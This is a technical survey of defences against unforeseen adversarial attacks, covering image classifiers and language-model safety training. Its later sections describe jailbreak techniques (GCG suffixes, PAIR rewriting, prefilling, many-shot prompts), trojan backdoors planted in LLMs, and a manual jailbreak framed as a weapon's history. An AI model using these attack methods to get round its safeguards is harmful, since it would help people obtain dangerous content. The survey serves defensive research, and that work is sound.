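Dai and colleagues also trained networks directly on all four test attacks, using the worst one for each image. They regard the results as an upper limit for a learner that does not know the attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a union accuracy of 27.2%, against 11.3% for the L2-trained network with the penalty, although its clean accuracy was 7.4 points lower. The gap was smaller on ImageNette, at 37.3% against 31.0% for L∞ training with the penalty. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet,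 the order reversed, and training on all four attacks gave 5.0% against 13.3% with the penalty. They suspect that the network trained on all four attacks had too little training, with 100 passes through the data instead of 200. An informed defence is therefore an upper limit only if it is trained well, and the specialists in UAR have the same weakness.

### Combining the penalty with perceptual training

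The penalty works with any set of training perturbations that can be searched, including the perceptual one. On CIFAR-10, adding it at an LPIPS bound of 0.5 gives most of the benefit of raising the bound to 1, with little loss of clean accuracy.

| LPIPS bound | Penalty weight λ | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
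| 1.0 | 0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

The last column shows accuracy under the perceptual attack LPA at a bound of 0.5. These perturbations are within the training bound in every row, so the rise from 2.2% to 29.7% is a gain in robustness to known perturbations. The union accuracy may have improved for the same reason, if many of the test images were inside the perceptual set. Kaufmann and colleagues report a smaller gain, from 26.2% to 29.5%, on the 100-class subset of ImageNet-UA, where some of the attacks probably fall outside the perceptual set.

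### How well the bound predicts the loss

To look for an expansion function in real networks, Dai and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18 networks against each of the two Lp attacks on CIFAR-10. Saving copies during training gave them 315 networks per attack. They then plotted variation over the training set against variation over various test sets. In each case, all the points lay below a straight line with a fairly small slope, even when the test attack was warping. When warping was the training attack, a straight line fitted poorly because test variation rose much faster when training variation was near zero than when it was larger.

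They then used the slopes to predict the loss under each test attack.

| Training attack | Test attack | Without penalty: predicted, measured | With penalty: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 12.85, 2.44 | 3.64, 1.76 |
| L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86, 0.93 | 2.64, 1.27 |
| L∞, 8/255 | Warping | 9.87, 5.13 | 3.05, 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | 18.52, 2.65 | 5.38, 1.77 |
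| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91, 1.93 | 1.16, 1.51 |
| L2, 0.5 | Warping | 16.51, 12.26 | 4.88, 2.10 |

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. Ten of the twelve predictions are higher than that, so they don't rule out performance worse than guessing. The other two, both for L2 at 1, are lower than the measured losses, which can't happen with a valid bound. This may be because the search for variation missed the pairs of images that were furthest apart.

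The second row shows another limit of the theory. The penalty reduced the predicted loss from 7.86 to 2.64, but the measured loss rose from 0.93 to 1.27. The theorem concerns the gap between L_T and L_S, and a network can have a small gap by doing badly on both. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores has no variation and no gap. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence for the penalty's practical value comes from the accuracy tables.

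### Learning by querying an attacker

The expansion function is an assumption about how T relates to S. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) assumes nothing about the perturbation set U and instead lets the learner query an attacker while it trains.

A learner that has no description of U can query a perfect attack oracle with a classifier and a labelled example (x, y). The oracle either certifies that the classifier gives the label y to everything in U(x) or returns a member of U(x) that the classifier gets wrong.

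The simplest of their algorithms works with any online learner, meaning a method that updates its classifier after each mistake:

1. Go through the training examples, sending the current classifier and each example to the oracle.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified perturbation, give it to the online learner with the correct label, and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Stop after a full pass in which the oracle finds nothing.

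The process ends because a good online learner makes a limited number of mistakes. The limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the number of mistakes the best online learner makes on the worst sequence of examples. Suppose each classifier is a boundary at one of 1,024 positions on a line. A learner that predicts with the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

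With Littlestone dimension d, the algorithm needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε training examples to reach a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. It makes at most about d queries for each training example. For the boundaries, with an error of 1%, a δ of 5% and the unknown constant set to 1, this comes to about 1,300 examples and 13,000 queries. These numbers don't depend on the size or shape of U. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class is correct on every perturbed input. Without that assumption, a related algorithm guarantees only a robust error of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus ε.

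A learner that does not know U has a general guarantee for fewer classes. With an explicit description of the perturbation set, it can succeed with any class of finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With only the oracle, it needs a class of finite Littlestone dimension. Boundaries that can sit anywhere on a continuous line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner can handle them if it knows U but has no general guarantee if it must query.

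More data can't replace queries to the oracle. Montasser and colleagues prove this by fixing one distribution of clean examples and choosing the perturbation set at random from many candidates. Even a learner that fully knows the clean distribution has to query the oracle to find out which set was chosen, and the number of queries it needs grows with the complexity of the class.

### What changes with an imperfect attacker

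A perfect oracle is usually impractical. Someone must program the perturbation set U into it, so that person needs the knowledge the learner lacks. Searching U exhaustively is also generally intractable, even when U is simple, and projected gradient descent can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier.

For an imperfect attacker, the same researchers give a method that keeps a classifier once it has survived enough attacks in a row. The method needs on the order of d·log(d/δ)/ε examples and as many queries, again assuming that some classifier in the class withstands the attacker. The guarantee covers only future attacks by that attacker, and only if the attacker does not adapt. A stronger attacker searching the same perturbation set may succeed much more often.

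Dai and colleagues found something similar in their experiments with recolouring. A network trained against a ten-step attack classified 86.6% of images correctly when tested with ten steps, but 39.1% when tested with a hundred. Both tests used the same perturbation set as training, but the hundred-step attack searched it more effectively. With variation regularisation, accuracy under a hundred steps was 72.9%.

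Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps updating after deployment. After each successful attack, the learner receives the misclassified input and its correct label. Again assuming that a fully robust classifier exists, even an attacker that changes its methods can succeed at most d times against the best online learner. This guarantee covers attacks that nobody foresaw, but some of them may have to succeed first. The protection comes from updating, so a score on a frozen model can't measure it.

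### When the learner has a list of candidates

Developers often know something about the perturbations without knowing the exact set. For example, they may be confident that the perturbations are small in some norm but unsure of the radius. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner study a learner that knows the true set belongs to a given class of candidates.

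The easiest case is when the candidate perturbation sets can be ordered so that any classifier a smaller set can fool is also vulnerable to every larger one, as with balls of increasing radius. If the class has finite VC dimension and contains a classifier that is fully robust to the true set, a learner can succeed from clean examples alone. It finds the largest candidate set to which some classifier in the class is fully robust on the training examples, then trains a classifier to be robust to it. The true set can't be larger than this one, so robustness to the chosen set implies robustness to the true set.

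This stops working if no classifier is fully robust. Suppose 60% of examples have label A and are at position 0 on a line, and the other 40% have label B and are at position 2. The attacker can move a point either by up to 0.5 or by up to 2.

- If the limit is 0.5, a boundary at 1 makes no errors.
- If the limit is 2, the attacker can move A points as far as position 2. The best classifier answers A everywhere within 2 of position 0, and gets the B examples wrong, an error of 40%.

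The boundary at 1 would fail on every example under the larger limit, and the other classifier would have a 40% error rate under the smaller limit, where zero error is possible. The clean examples are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to choose between the classifiers, however many it has. A single oracle query is enough to choose. The learner submits the boundary at 1 and the point at 0, and checks whether the oracle finds an attack.

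Lechner and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect oracle can solve this problem for ordered candidates, and for a finite number of ordered groups, whenever the class has finite VC dimension. This includes the continuous boundaries that Montasser and colleagues' learner could not handle without knowledge of the set. A little knowledge about the perturbations therefore makes the queries much more useful.

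Letting the classifier abstain can sometimes replace the oracle. Suppose a learner has two candidate perturbation sets and can train a separate classifier fully robust to each. The combined system answers only when both classifiers agree. Both are right on clean inputs, and at least one is right under either attack, so the system then answers correctly or abstains. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining as a success on perturbed inputs but as an error on clean ones, so their guarantee differs from one about robust accuracy.

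### What a held-out test can establish

No defence can guarantee robustness to an unknown perturbation set without some restriction on that set. For any classifier that uses more than one label, we can add to each S(x) an image that the classifier puts in a different class. The classifier's accuracy over the resulting set T is then zero. Many of the added images would look nothing like x, but ruling them out requires an assumption about which changes are allowed.

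A good score on held-out attacks is therefore evidence about those attacks, and about others only so far as some assumption connects them. Testers can check parts of such an assumption. For variation regularisation, they could measure the trained networks' variation over each held-out attack. If the networks varied very little over the training set but a lot over a held-out attack, that would be strong evidence that no useful expansion function exists for that attack.

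Access to an attacker also has to count as knowledge of the perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much information about this set a learner uses. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through 50,000 images queries its attacker ten million times, and each query returns a perturbed image to learn from. A developer who instead runs a held-out attack five times to choose λ gets only five accuracy figures. These give far less information, but the attack is no longer held out.

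## Latent adversarial training compared with input-space training on held-out attacks

Variation regularisation penalises a network whose features change too much when its input changes. In latent adversarial training, an attack changes the activations of a hidden layer, within a bound, and the network learns to give the right output anyway. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether this protects against unforeseen attacks better than training on perturbed inputs. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper describes the broader problem as a gap between the failures developers find and the ones they don't, and wants researchers to shrink the gap and estimate its size.

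### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Let h be the part of a network that turns an input into activations, and g the part that turns those activations into an output. Input-space adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ + δ)), yᵢ ) ]

and latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ ) ]

where θ contains the weights of both parts. Only the position of δ differs. Projected gradient descent finds it in both cases.

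Casper and colleagues hypothesise that a failure which is hard to find by searching inputs may be easier to trigger by perturbing the activations. The space of possible inputs is vast, but hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. For example, if a rare pattern in a photograph switches on neurons that lead to a wrong label, a search over activations can switch on the same neurons without finding the pattern.

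A latent perturbation can also reach activations that no input produces. Take a layer with two neurons, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). At least one of them is always zero. The input x = 1 gives (1, 0), and a latent perturbation of (0, 0.5) changes this to (1, 0.5), which no input can produce. The researchers think this extra freedom might let the method cover failures that developers miss, but it could also waste training on irrelevant states. They therefore clip every activation to the range between the smallest and largest activations in the current batch. All neurons share this range, which includes 0 to 1 in this example, so clipping would still allow (1, 0.5).

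If every image in an attack's perturbation set has activations within ε of h(x), and latent training has made g give the right label throughout that ball, then the network classifies the whole set correctly. Self-bounded perceptual training relies on similar reasoning but searches for actual images rather than just activations. Casper and colleagues do not report how far their test attacks moved the activations, so we don't know which attacks, if any, stayed within ε.

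The bound is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge. If training doubled all the activations and halved the weights that a following linear layer applies to them, the outputs would stay the same, but a perturbation of the same size would have half the effect. In one experiment, they avoided this by setting the bound as a fixed proportion of the activations' size.

### The image experiment

Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs that they had poisoned with eight trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, and four were natural features already present in some images. They then fine-tuned the network on clean photographs for one epoch, a single pass through the data, using one of three methods:

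- input-space training against Lp changes to the pixels
- latent training against changes to the activations
- training with random changes to the activations, of the same size as the latent attack's

The random changes were a control. If they worked as well as the latent attack, searching for harmful activations would add nothing to noise.

The latent attack perturbed the activations just after the last convolutional block. In a ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one linear layer come after this point, so the attack worked on the network's most abstract features. The search also takes little compute, because each step reruns only those last operations.

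The test covered 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA suite, none of which were used in training. The researchers left out projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method because both make the same kind of bounded pixel change as the input-space training.

The comparison uses checkpoints saved during training with many perturbation bounds. A larger bound usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so comparing one network per method would have been unfair. A plot shows each checkpoint's change in clean accuracy against its change in robust accuracy. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one measure without losing on the other.

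Every checkpoint on the frontier came from latent training, so for any network trained with pixel attacks or random noise, some latent-trained network was at least as good on both measures. Latent training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than input-space training did. Its advantage was also 68% for removing the patch trojans, but only 1.5% for removing the trojans with natural triggers.

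### What the area under a frontier hides

The 68% means that latent training enlarged the area by 68% more than input-space training did, whether the two increases were 1.68 and 1 units or 16.8 and 10. A developer can't work out from it how many more attacked images the network gets right at an acceptable clean accuracy. As with UA2, the comparison also lacks specialists, which would show how much robustness was attainable.

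An area can also favour a method that is worse where it matters. Here are the best robust accuracies of two invented methods at different requirements for clean accuracy:

| Clean accuracy of at least | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12% | 8% |
| 70% | 14% | 12% |
| 65% | 16% | 26% |

If each row covers a band five points wide, the area is 5 × (12 + 14 + 16) = 210 for P and 5 × (8 + 12 + 26) = 230 for Q. Q has the larger area, yet P is better for anyone who needs a clean accuracy of 70% or more. This can happen whenever two frontiers cross, but it can't have happened in the image experiment, because latent training supplied every point on the frontier.

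The frontier is also built from checkpoints selected using their accuracy under the held-out attacks, which a developer wouldn't know when choosing a perturbation bound and a stopping time. This selection favours the method whose results vary more, because only its best runs count. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable and harder to configure than input-space training, so a typical user might see a smaller advantage than the frontier suggests.

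ImageNet-UA's division into core and development attacks makes it possible to avoid this problem. A tester could choose one checkpoint per method by its accuracy under the development attacks, then compare the chosen checkpoints on the core attacks. This would measure the robustness a developer could obtain in practice.

### Why pixel training made most checkpoints less robust

In most of the input-space runs, most checkpoints were less robust to the 18 attacks than the network was before that training. This seems to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues, whose L∞ training made a ResNet-50 more robust to all eight core attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because the earlier work showed that Lp training can improve robustness to these attacks, and it did so in some of their own checkpoints and runs.

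That reply makes the two results compatible but doesn't explain why harm was so common in one study and absent in the other's main comparison. The studies differ in the amount of training, and a single epoch of fine-tuning may disturb a network's existing features without building the robustness that full adversarial training produces.

Attack strength could also matter. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, L∞ training raised accuracy under optimised effects but lowered it under random ones. Weakly optimised attacks would behave more like the random ones, which would make pixel training look harmful. Casper and colleagues don't state the strengths they used. Running their 18 attacks, at the same settings, on one of the fully trained networks from the earlier study would help separate the two explanations.

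The 68% is less impressive if one epoch is too short for pixel training to work. In that case, the experiment shows that latent training is better for brief fine-tuning, but not which method is better when both get as much training as they need.

### Text classification and the choice of layer

For text, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model, to detect descriptions of people being injured. They tested it on adversarial examples written by people and measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text describing an injury above a random text that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

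Latent training improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than the baseline did, and by 1.0% more for removing trojans. Latent-trained models did not make up the whole frontier this time, and their advantage was at the "elbow", where clean and robust performance are most evenly balanced.

The baseline was also more similar to latent training than in the image experiment. Gradient steps can't change one word into another, so the input-space attack perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input text in the network. According to the paper, embeddings can be viewed as a network's first hidden state. The test therefore compared perturbing the embeddings with perturbing layer 3, which may be one reason the difference was small.

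Casper and colleagues say they chose which layer to attack by sweeping for high clean and robust performance. An appendix gives the sweep for text classification, in which layer 3 had the best scores, averaged over three runs. The robust score came from the same human-written attacks as the main result. The held-out attacks therefore appear to have guided the choice of layer, which would make them development attacks.

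Choosing the layer with the best score favours latent training, because input-space training has no layer to choose. Suppose ten layers are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest score will, on average, overstate that layer's performance by about 0.8 points. This selection effect could account for much of a small gain. However, most early layers did fairly well in the sweep, so a developer who picked a different early layer would probably have lost little.

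For images, the paper reports which layer was chosen but not the results of the sweep over layers. The only robustness measures in that experiment were the 18 attacks and the trojans, so one or both probably guided the choice. Choosing between layers that differ only by chance seems unlikely to produce a 68% advantage. But if the layers really differ a lot, a developer without the test attacks might choose a bad one and get a much smaller advantage.

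### Mixed results in text generation

The text-generation experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's open language model with seven billion parameters. Casper and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, with eight trojans that each linked a keyword to a nonsense sentence. They then trained it on desirable texts alone, with perturbations to the embeddings, perturbations to layer 4 of 32, or random perturbations. A good method would make the model less likely to produce the undesirable texts and the nonsense sentences, but still likely to produce the desirable texts.

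| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | No clear difference | Latent training better |
| BeaverTails | Latent training better | Embedding training better |

The trojans were identical in both experiments, so the reversal in the last column must depend on the other data. In some runs, all three kinds of training made the trojans more entrenched. These experiments also did not test a held-out attack in the usual sense, since the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to certain texts and did not try to jailbreak it.

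*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) nevertheless describes this work as showing that latent perturbations significantly improve robustness to novel attacks and trojans. The image results support that description for most tests, but the text results are too small and inconsistent to support it.

### A targeted version against training on a known jailbreak

The latent attack so far has been untargeted, which means that it makes the desired output less likely without aiming at any particular failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer r and a refusal c, the attack solves

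min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of [ −log P(r | h(x) + δ) − log( 1 − P(c | h(x) + δ) ) ]

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains under the perturbation to do the opposite, with a further term that preserves its behaviour on ordinary requests.

The developer has to supply examples of harmful answers but needs no jailbreak prompts. This is a different kind of partial knowledge from a perceptual bound, because the developer knows which outputs count as failures but not which inputs will cause them.

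Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with methods that perturb embeddings, or both embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. R2D2 trains on prompts produced by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The test included GCG, so R2D2 had already trained on one of the test attacks.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. All the trained models also had ordinary training to refuse harmful requests.

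| Attack | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, R2D2 | Llama-2, embeddings | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, refusal training only | Llama-3, embeddings and latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

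In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Prefilling supplies the start of the target model's answer. AutoPrompt is another token search guided by gradients, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

On Llama-2, R2D2, which trains against GCG, was more robust than embedding training to GCG and the similar AutoPrompt, but less robust to the other three attacks. Adding the latent attack to embedding training gave the best average robustness. That combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes through the model and about 36 times less processor time.

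The Llama-3 results show a large improvement over refusal training, with a 2.6-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They don't isolate the effect of latent training, because the comparison adds both embedding and latent perturbations at once.

The evidence that R2D2 carries over poorly to PAIR depends on the grader. The rates above come from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that assesses whether an answer is really harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers it marked as successful attacks were false positives. When they used the HarmBench grader instead, the difference between R2D2 and embedding training under PAIR almost disappeared (18.0% against 17.7%), while R2D2's lead under GCG grew (2.8% against 8.0%).

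They also trained Llama-3 with the untargeted attack. This harmed general performance less than training with the targeted attack, and it protected the model about as well or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Knowledge of the harmful outputs therefore improved protection against some attacks more than others.

Targeting helped more clearly against backdoors, also called trojans. The researchers took five language models with hidden keyword triggers and trained them without the triggers, using a separate set of harmful texts. One model's answers scored −12.9 for safety when the trigger was present. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding the latent attack raised it to 2.7. Latent training did much better than preference training alone on all five models, whereas the untargeted version had mixed results.

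It is less clear how far the jailbreak tests were held out. Sheshadri and colleagues tried different layers before settling on four evenly spaced ones, and swept over perturbation bounds in every experiment, but they do not say whether the test attacks guided these choices. They also searched for jailbreaks by hand, which played no part in the tuning, and they succeeded. One prompt that worked asked about the history of a homemade weapon and then how to make it.

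### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Input-space training on language models has improved as well. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) found that training against short adversarial suffixes helps against longer ones. Attack success rises with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. With training suffixes of 20 tokens, the ratio is 0.5 for a test suffix of 100 tokens and 1 for one of 400. A developer can therefore prepare a model for long suffixes by training on short ones, which takes less compute. But a longer suffix is a stronger version of a known attack, so the result doesn't show whether this training helps against persuasive rewording or prefilling.

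In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that targeted latent training is also narrow, because it repeatedly drives the model towards similar harmful answers, whereas real jailbreaks lead to role-play, code, hypothetical stories and answers in other languages. They make the same objection to methods that remove a single "refusal direction" from the activations, since these tend to produce only direct compliance.

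Their alternative learns several perturbations at once, each meant to change the model's behaviour in a different way. They inject each perturbation at a shallow layer, measure the average shift it causes at a deeper layer across many harmful requests, and make these shifts the columns of a matrix. The search then maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For example, two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they are perpendicular, so the search favours perturbations that are both strong and different from each other. They then train the model to refuse under all of these perturbations.

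Chen and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with seven kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, automated rewriting, translation and requests disguised as code. They report that the method produced a wider range of harmful behaviour during training and improved robustness to jailbreaks, without making the models refuse too many harmless requests. Their baselines were targeted latent training and three later latent methods, all trained with the same adapter settings for each model, which makes the comparison fairer than one between scores from different papers.

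Those baselines don't include R2D2, so the experiment adds nothing to the comparison between latent training and training on a known attack. The language models in these three latent-training papers are also small, with no more than about eight billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues list model scale among the limits of their work.

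## Defences trained on an explicit or learned model of the perturbations

R2D2, which trains a language model on prompts from one named attack, is about the simplest kind of known-model defence. Most developers have to prepare for several kinds of change, and some changes have no formula. For example, the developers of a car that must read road signs in winter might expect pixel noise from the camera, warping from the lens, and snow. They can write procedures for noise and warping and train on both. For snow, they could collect photographs and train a second network to turn clear pictures into snowy ones.

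### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied two ways of combining attacks. For m attacks with perturbation sets S₁ to Sₘ, average training minimises the mean of the worst-case losses,

(1/m) · Σᵢ [ max over x′ ∈ Sᵢ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

and worst-case training minimises the largest of them,

max over i of [ max over x′ ∈ Sᵢ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

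Suppose a model's loss on an image of a sign is 0.3 under noise and 1.5 under warping. Average training reduces the mean of the two losses, initially 0.9. Worst-case training reduces only the loss on the warped copy until it falls below the loss on the noisy copy. Both methods require a separate search for each attack at every training step.

The cost of covering several attacks can be measured as regret, which is the specialist's robust accuracy on an attack minus that of the network being judged. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on all four of their test attacks, the regrets in percentage points are:

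| Attack | Average training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 9.1 | 23.3 |
| L2 | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| Warping | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| Recolouring | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Average training and worst-case training have similar mean regret, 12.8 and 13.9 points, but it is distributed differently across the attacks. Average training loses 33.6 points on warping and little elsewhere, while worst-case training loses more on the pixel attacks in exchange for higher accuracy on warping. Raising the lowest per-attack accuracy also gives worst-case training the higher union accuracy, 21.4% against 14.7%.

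These regrets are probably too low, because the warping and recolouring specialists had trained on too narrow a range. Worst-case training falls 36.1 points short of the retrained specialists on warping and 17.4 points short on recolouring.

### Why one network may have to choose

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, every classifier faces a trade-off between robustness to some pairs of perturbation types. One such setting has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that always equals y, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is random, with mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features classifies 97.7% of clean examples correctly, and one that uses the strong feature classifies all of them correctly.

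- An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move every weak mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The strong feature hardly changes.
- An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from y to −y. Spread over the weak features, the same budget would move each by only 0.0002.

A classifier can resist the L∞ attacker by using the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by using the weak ones, but it can't resist both. An example with label +1 after the L∞ attack and an example with label −1 after the L1 attack both have a strong feature of +1 and weak features with means of −0.02. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%.

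More data or a larger network wouldn't help in this example, so the problem differs from the overfitting that Kang and colleagues found when they trained on L∞ and Elastic together. The example also doesn't show how large the trade-off is for photographs. People can recognise a road sign after either kind of small pixel change, so features that survive both must exist. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* still attributes the modest gains from multi-attack training to a conflict between training objectives.

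### Multi steepest descent

In worst-case training, the searches run separately and the developer compares them only at the end. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into a single search called multi steepest descent. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. From the current perturbation δ, take the steepest step for each norm. For L∞ this changes every pixel value by the same amount, for L2 it changes them in proportion to the gradient, and for L1 it changes only the few with the largest gradients.
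2. Pull each result back into the ball for its norm.
3. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The search could begin with a large change to a few pixels and then switch to a small change to every pixel, which no single-norm search would do. It always ends inside one of the balls because its last step includes a projection.

The method requires all the attacks to change the same list of numbers. A step that changes pixel noise can't continue from one that moves a snowflake, so a developer who wants to train against both noise and snow has to use average or worst-case training instead.

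The regret table includes only tests on the attacks used in training, which fall within the perturbation model. Evidence on perturbations outside the model is limited. Kang and colleagues' joint L∞ and L2 training gave a slight gain on L1, and the Meta Noise Generator showed no clear advantage over single-norm training.

### One network for a range of strengths

The September 2026 paper on a continuum of threat levels addresses the conflict between defending against weak and strong attacks of the same norm by giving the network the attack's strength as an extra input. A small added network converts the L∞ limit into a scale and a shift for each feature channel, so that one set of weights can behave like several models specialised for different attack strengths. This added network increases the parameter count of a ResNet-18 by 4.6%. Training draws a random limit between 0 and 8/255 for each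 attack.

The CIFAR-10 results below show what happens when the network has the right limit and when it has the wrong one.

| Actual limit | Specialist for that limit (%) | Given the actual limit (%) | Always given 0 (%) | Always given 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 87.4 |
| 1/255 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| 2/255 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| 4/255 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 69.8 |
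| 8/255 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 45.2 |

Given the right limit, one network does about as well as five specialised networks. But a defender doesn't know an attack's strength in advance. With the limit fixed at zero, the network gets 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 11.7% under the strongest attack. With it fixed at 8/255, the network gets 87.4% and 45.2%. No fixed setting gives both 93.9% and 45.2%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* leaves estimating the strength to future work. Oddly, under attacks of 4/255, accuracy is 3.4 points higher when the network is given the wrong limit of 8/255 than when it is given the right one.

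The paper also tests limits not used in training. At 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, the network scores 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4%, about 3 to 4 points above the best ordinary adversarially trained network. All three limits lie between ones it trained on, so the test measures interpolation, and every attack is still a bounded pixel change. The method doesn't always work even within its range. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network, it scores 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

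### Learning snow from unmatched photographs

Nobody has an equation for what a snowstorm does to a photograph. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the equation with a model of natural variation, G(x, δ), which takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers δ and returns a changed image. One value of δ might give a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. Adversarial training then becomes

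min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

where w is the classifier's weights and Δ the set of allowed values. Choosing G(x, δ) = x + δ gives back ordinary pixel attacks, and choosing a rotation by angle δ gives robustness to rotation. For snow, the researchers learn G before they train the classifier. Their Δ is a box with eight dimensions for road signs and two for small digit images.

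Fitting G requires a pile of clear photographs (domain A) and a pile of snowy ones (domain B). They don't need labels, and the same sign doesn't have to appear in both. The aim is that clear images with random values of δ should come out looking, as a collection, like domain B:

min over θ of d( P_B, distribution of G_θ(x, δ) for x ~ P_A and random δ )

where d is a distance between distributions. In practice, the researchers use MUNIT, an image-translation system that separates an image into content and style. Decoding a clear sign's content with different styles gives different kinds of snow.

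G can match the collections without matching individual signs. If half the signs in each collection say "stop" and half say "yield", a G that adds snow and swaps the two signs matches domain B perfectly but gives every training image the wrong label. If most of the snowy photographs come from motorways, G may also learn to add a motorway. MUNIT's separation of content from style helps prevent such errors, but the formula doesn't rule them out. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that learned models may fail to reflect natural conditions.

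### Three ways to train with the model

Once G exists, Robey and colleagues offer three algorithms, each of which also trains on the unaltered images:

- Model-based Robust Training (MRT) draws k random values of δ and trains on the one that gives the highest loss.
- Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT) searches for a harmful δ with k gradient steps, as in projected gradient descent.
- Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA) draws k random values and trains on all of them, without looking for the worst.

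As printed, the pseudocode for MRT sums the losses over each batch before comparing them, so it selects the worst of k batches instead of the worst version of each sign. This makes the search much weaker. If the losses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the worst of ten draws for each image would raise the mean loss by about 1.5, but keeping the worst of ten batches of 64 images would raise it by only about 0.2. If the experiments used the same rule, MRT was close to random augmentation, which would explain why it and MDA score within about 2.5 points of each other on all seven shifts in one of the main comparisons.

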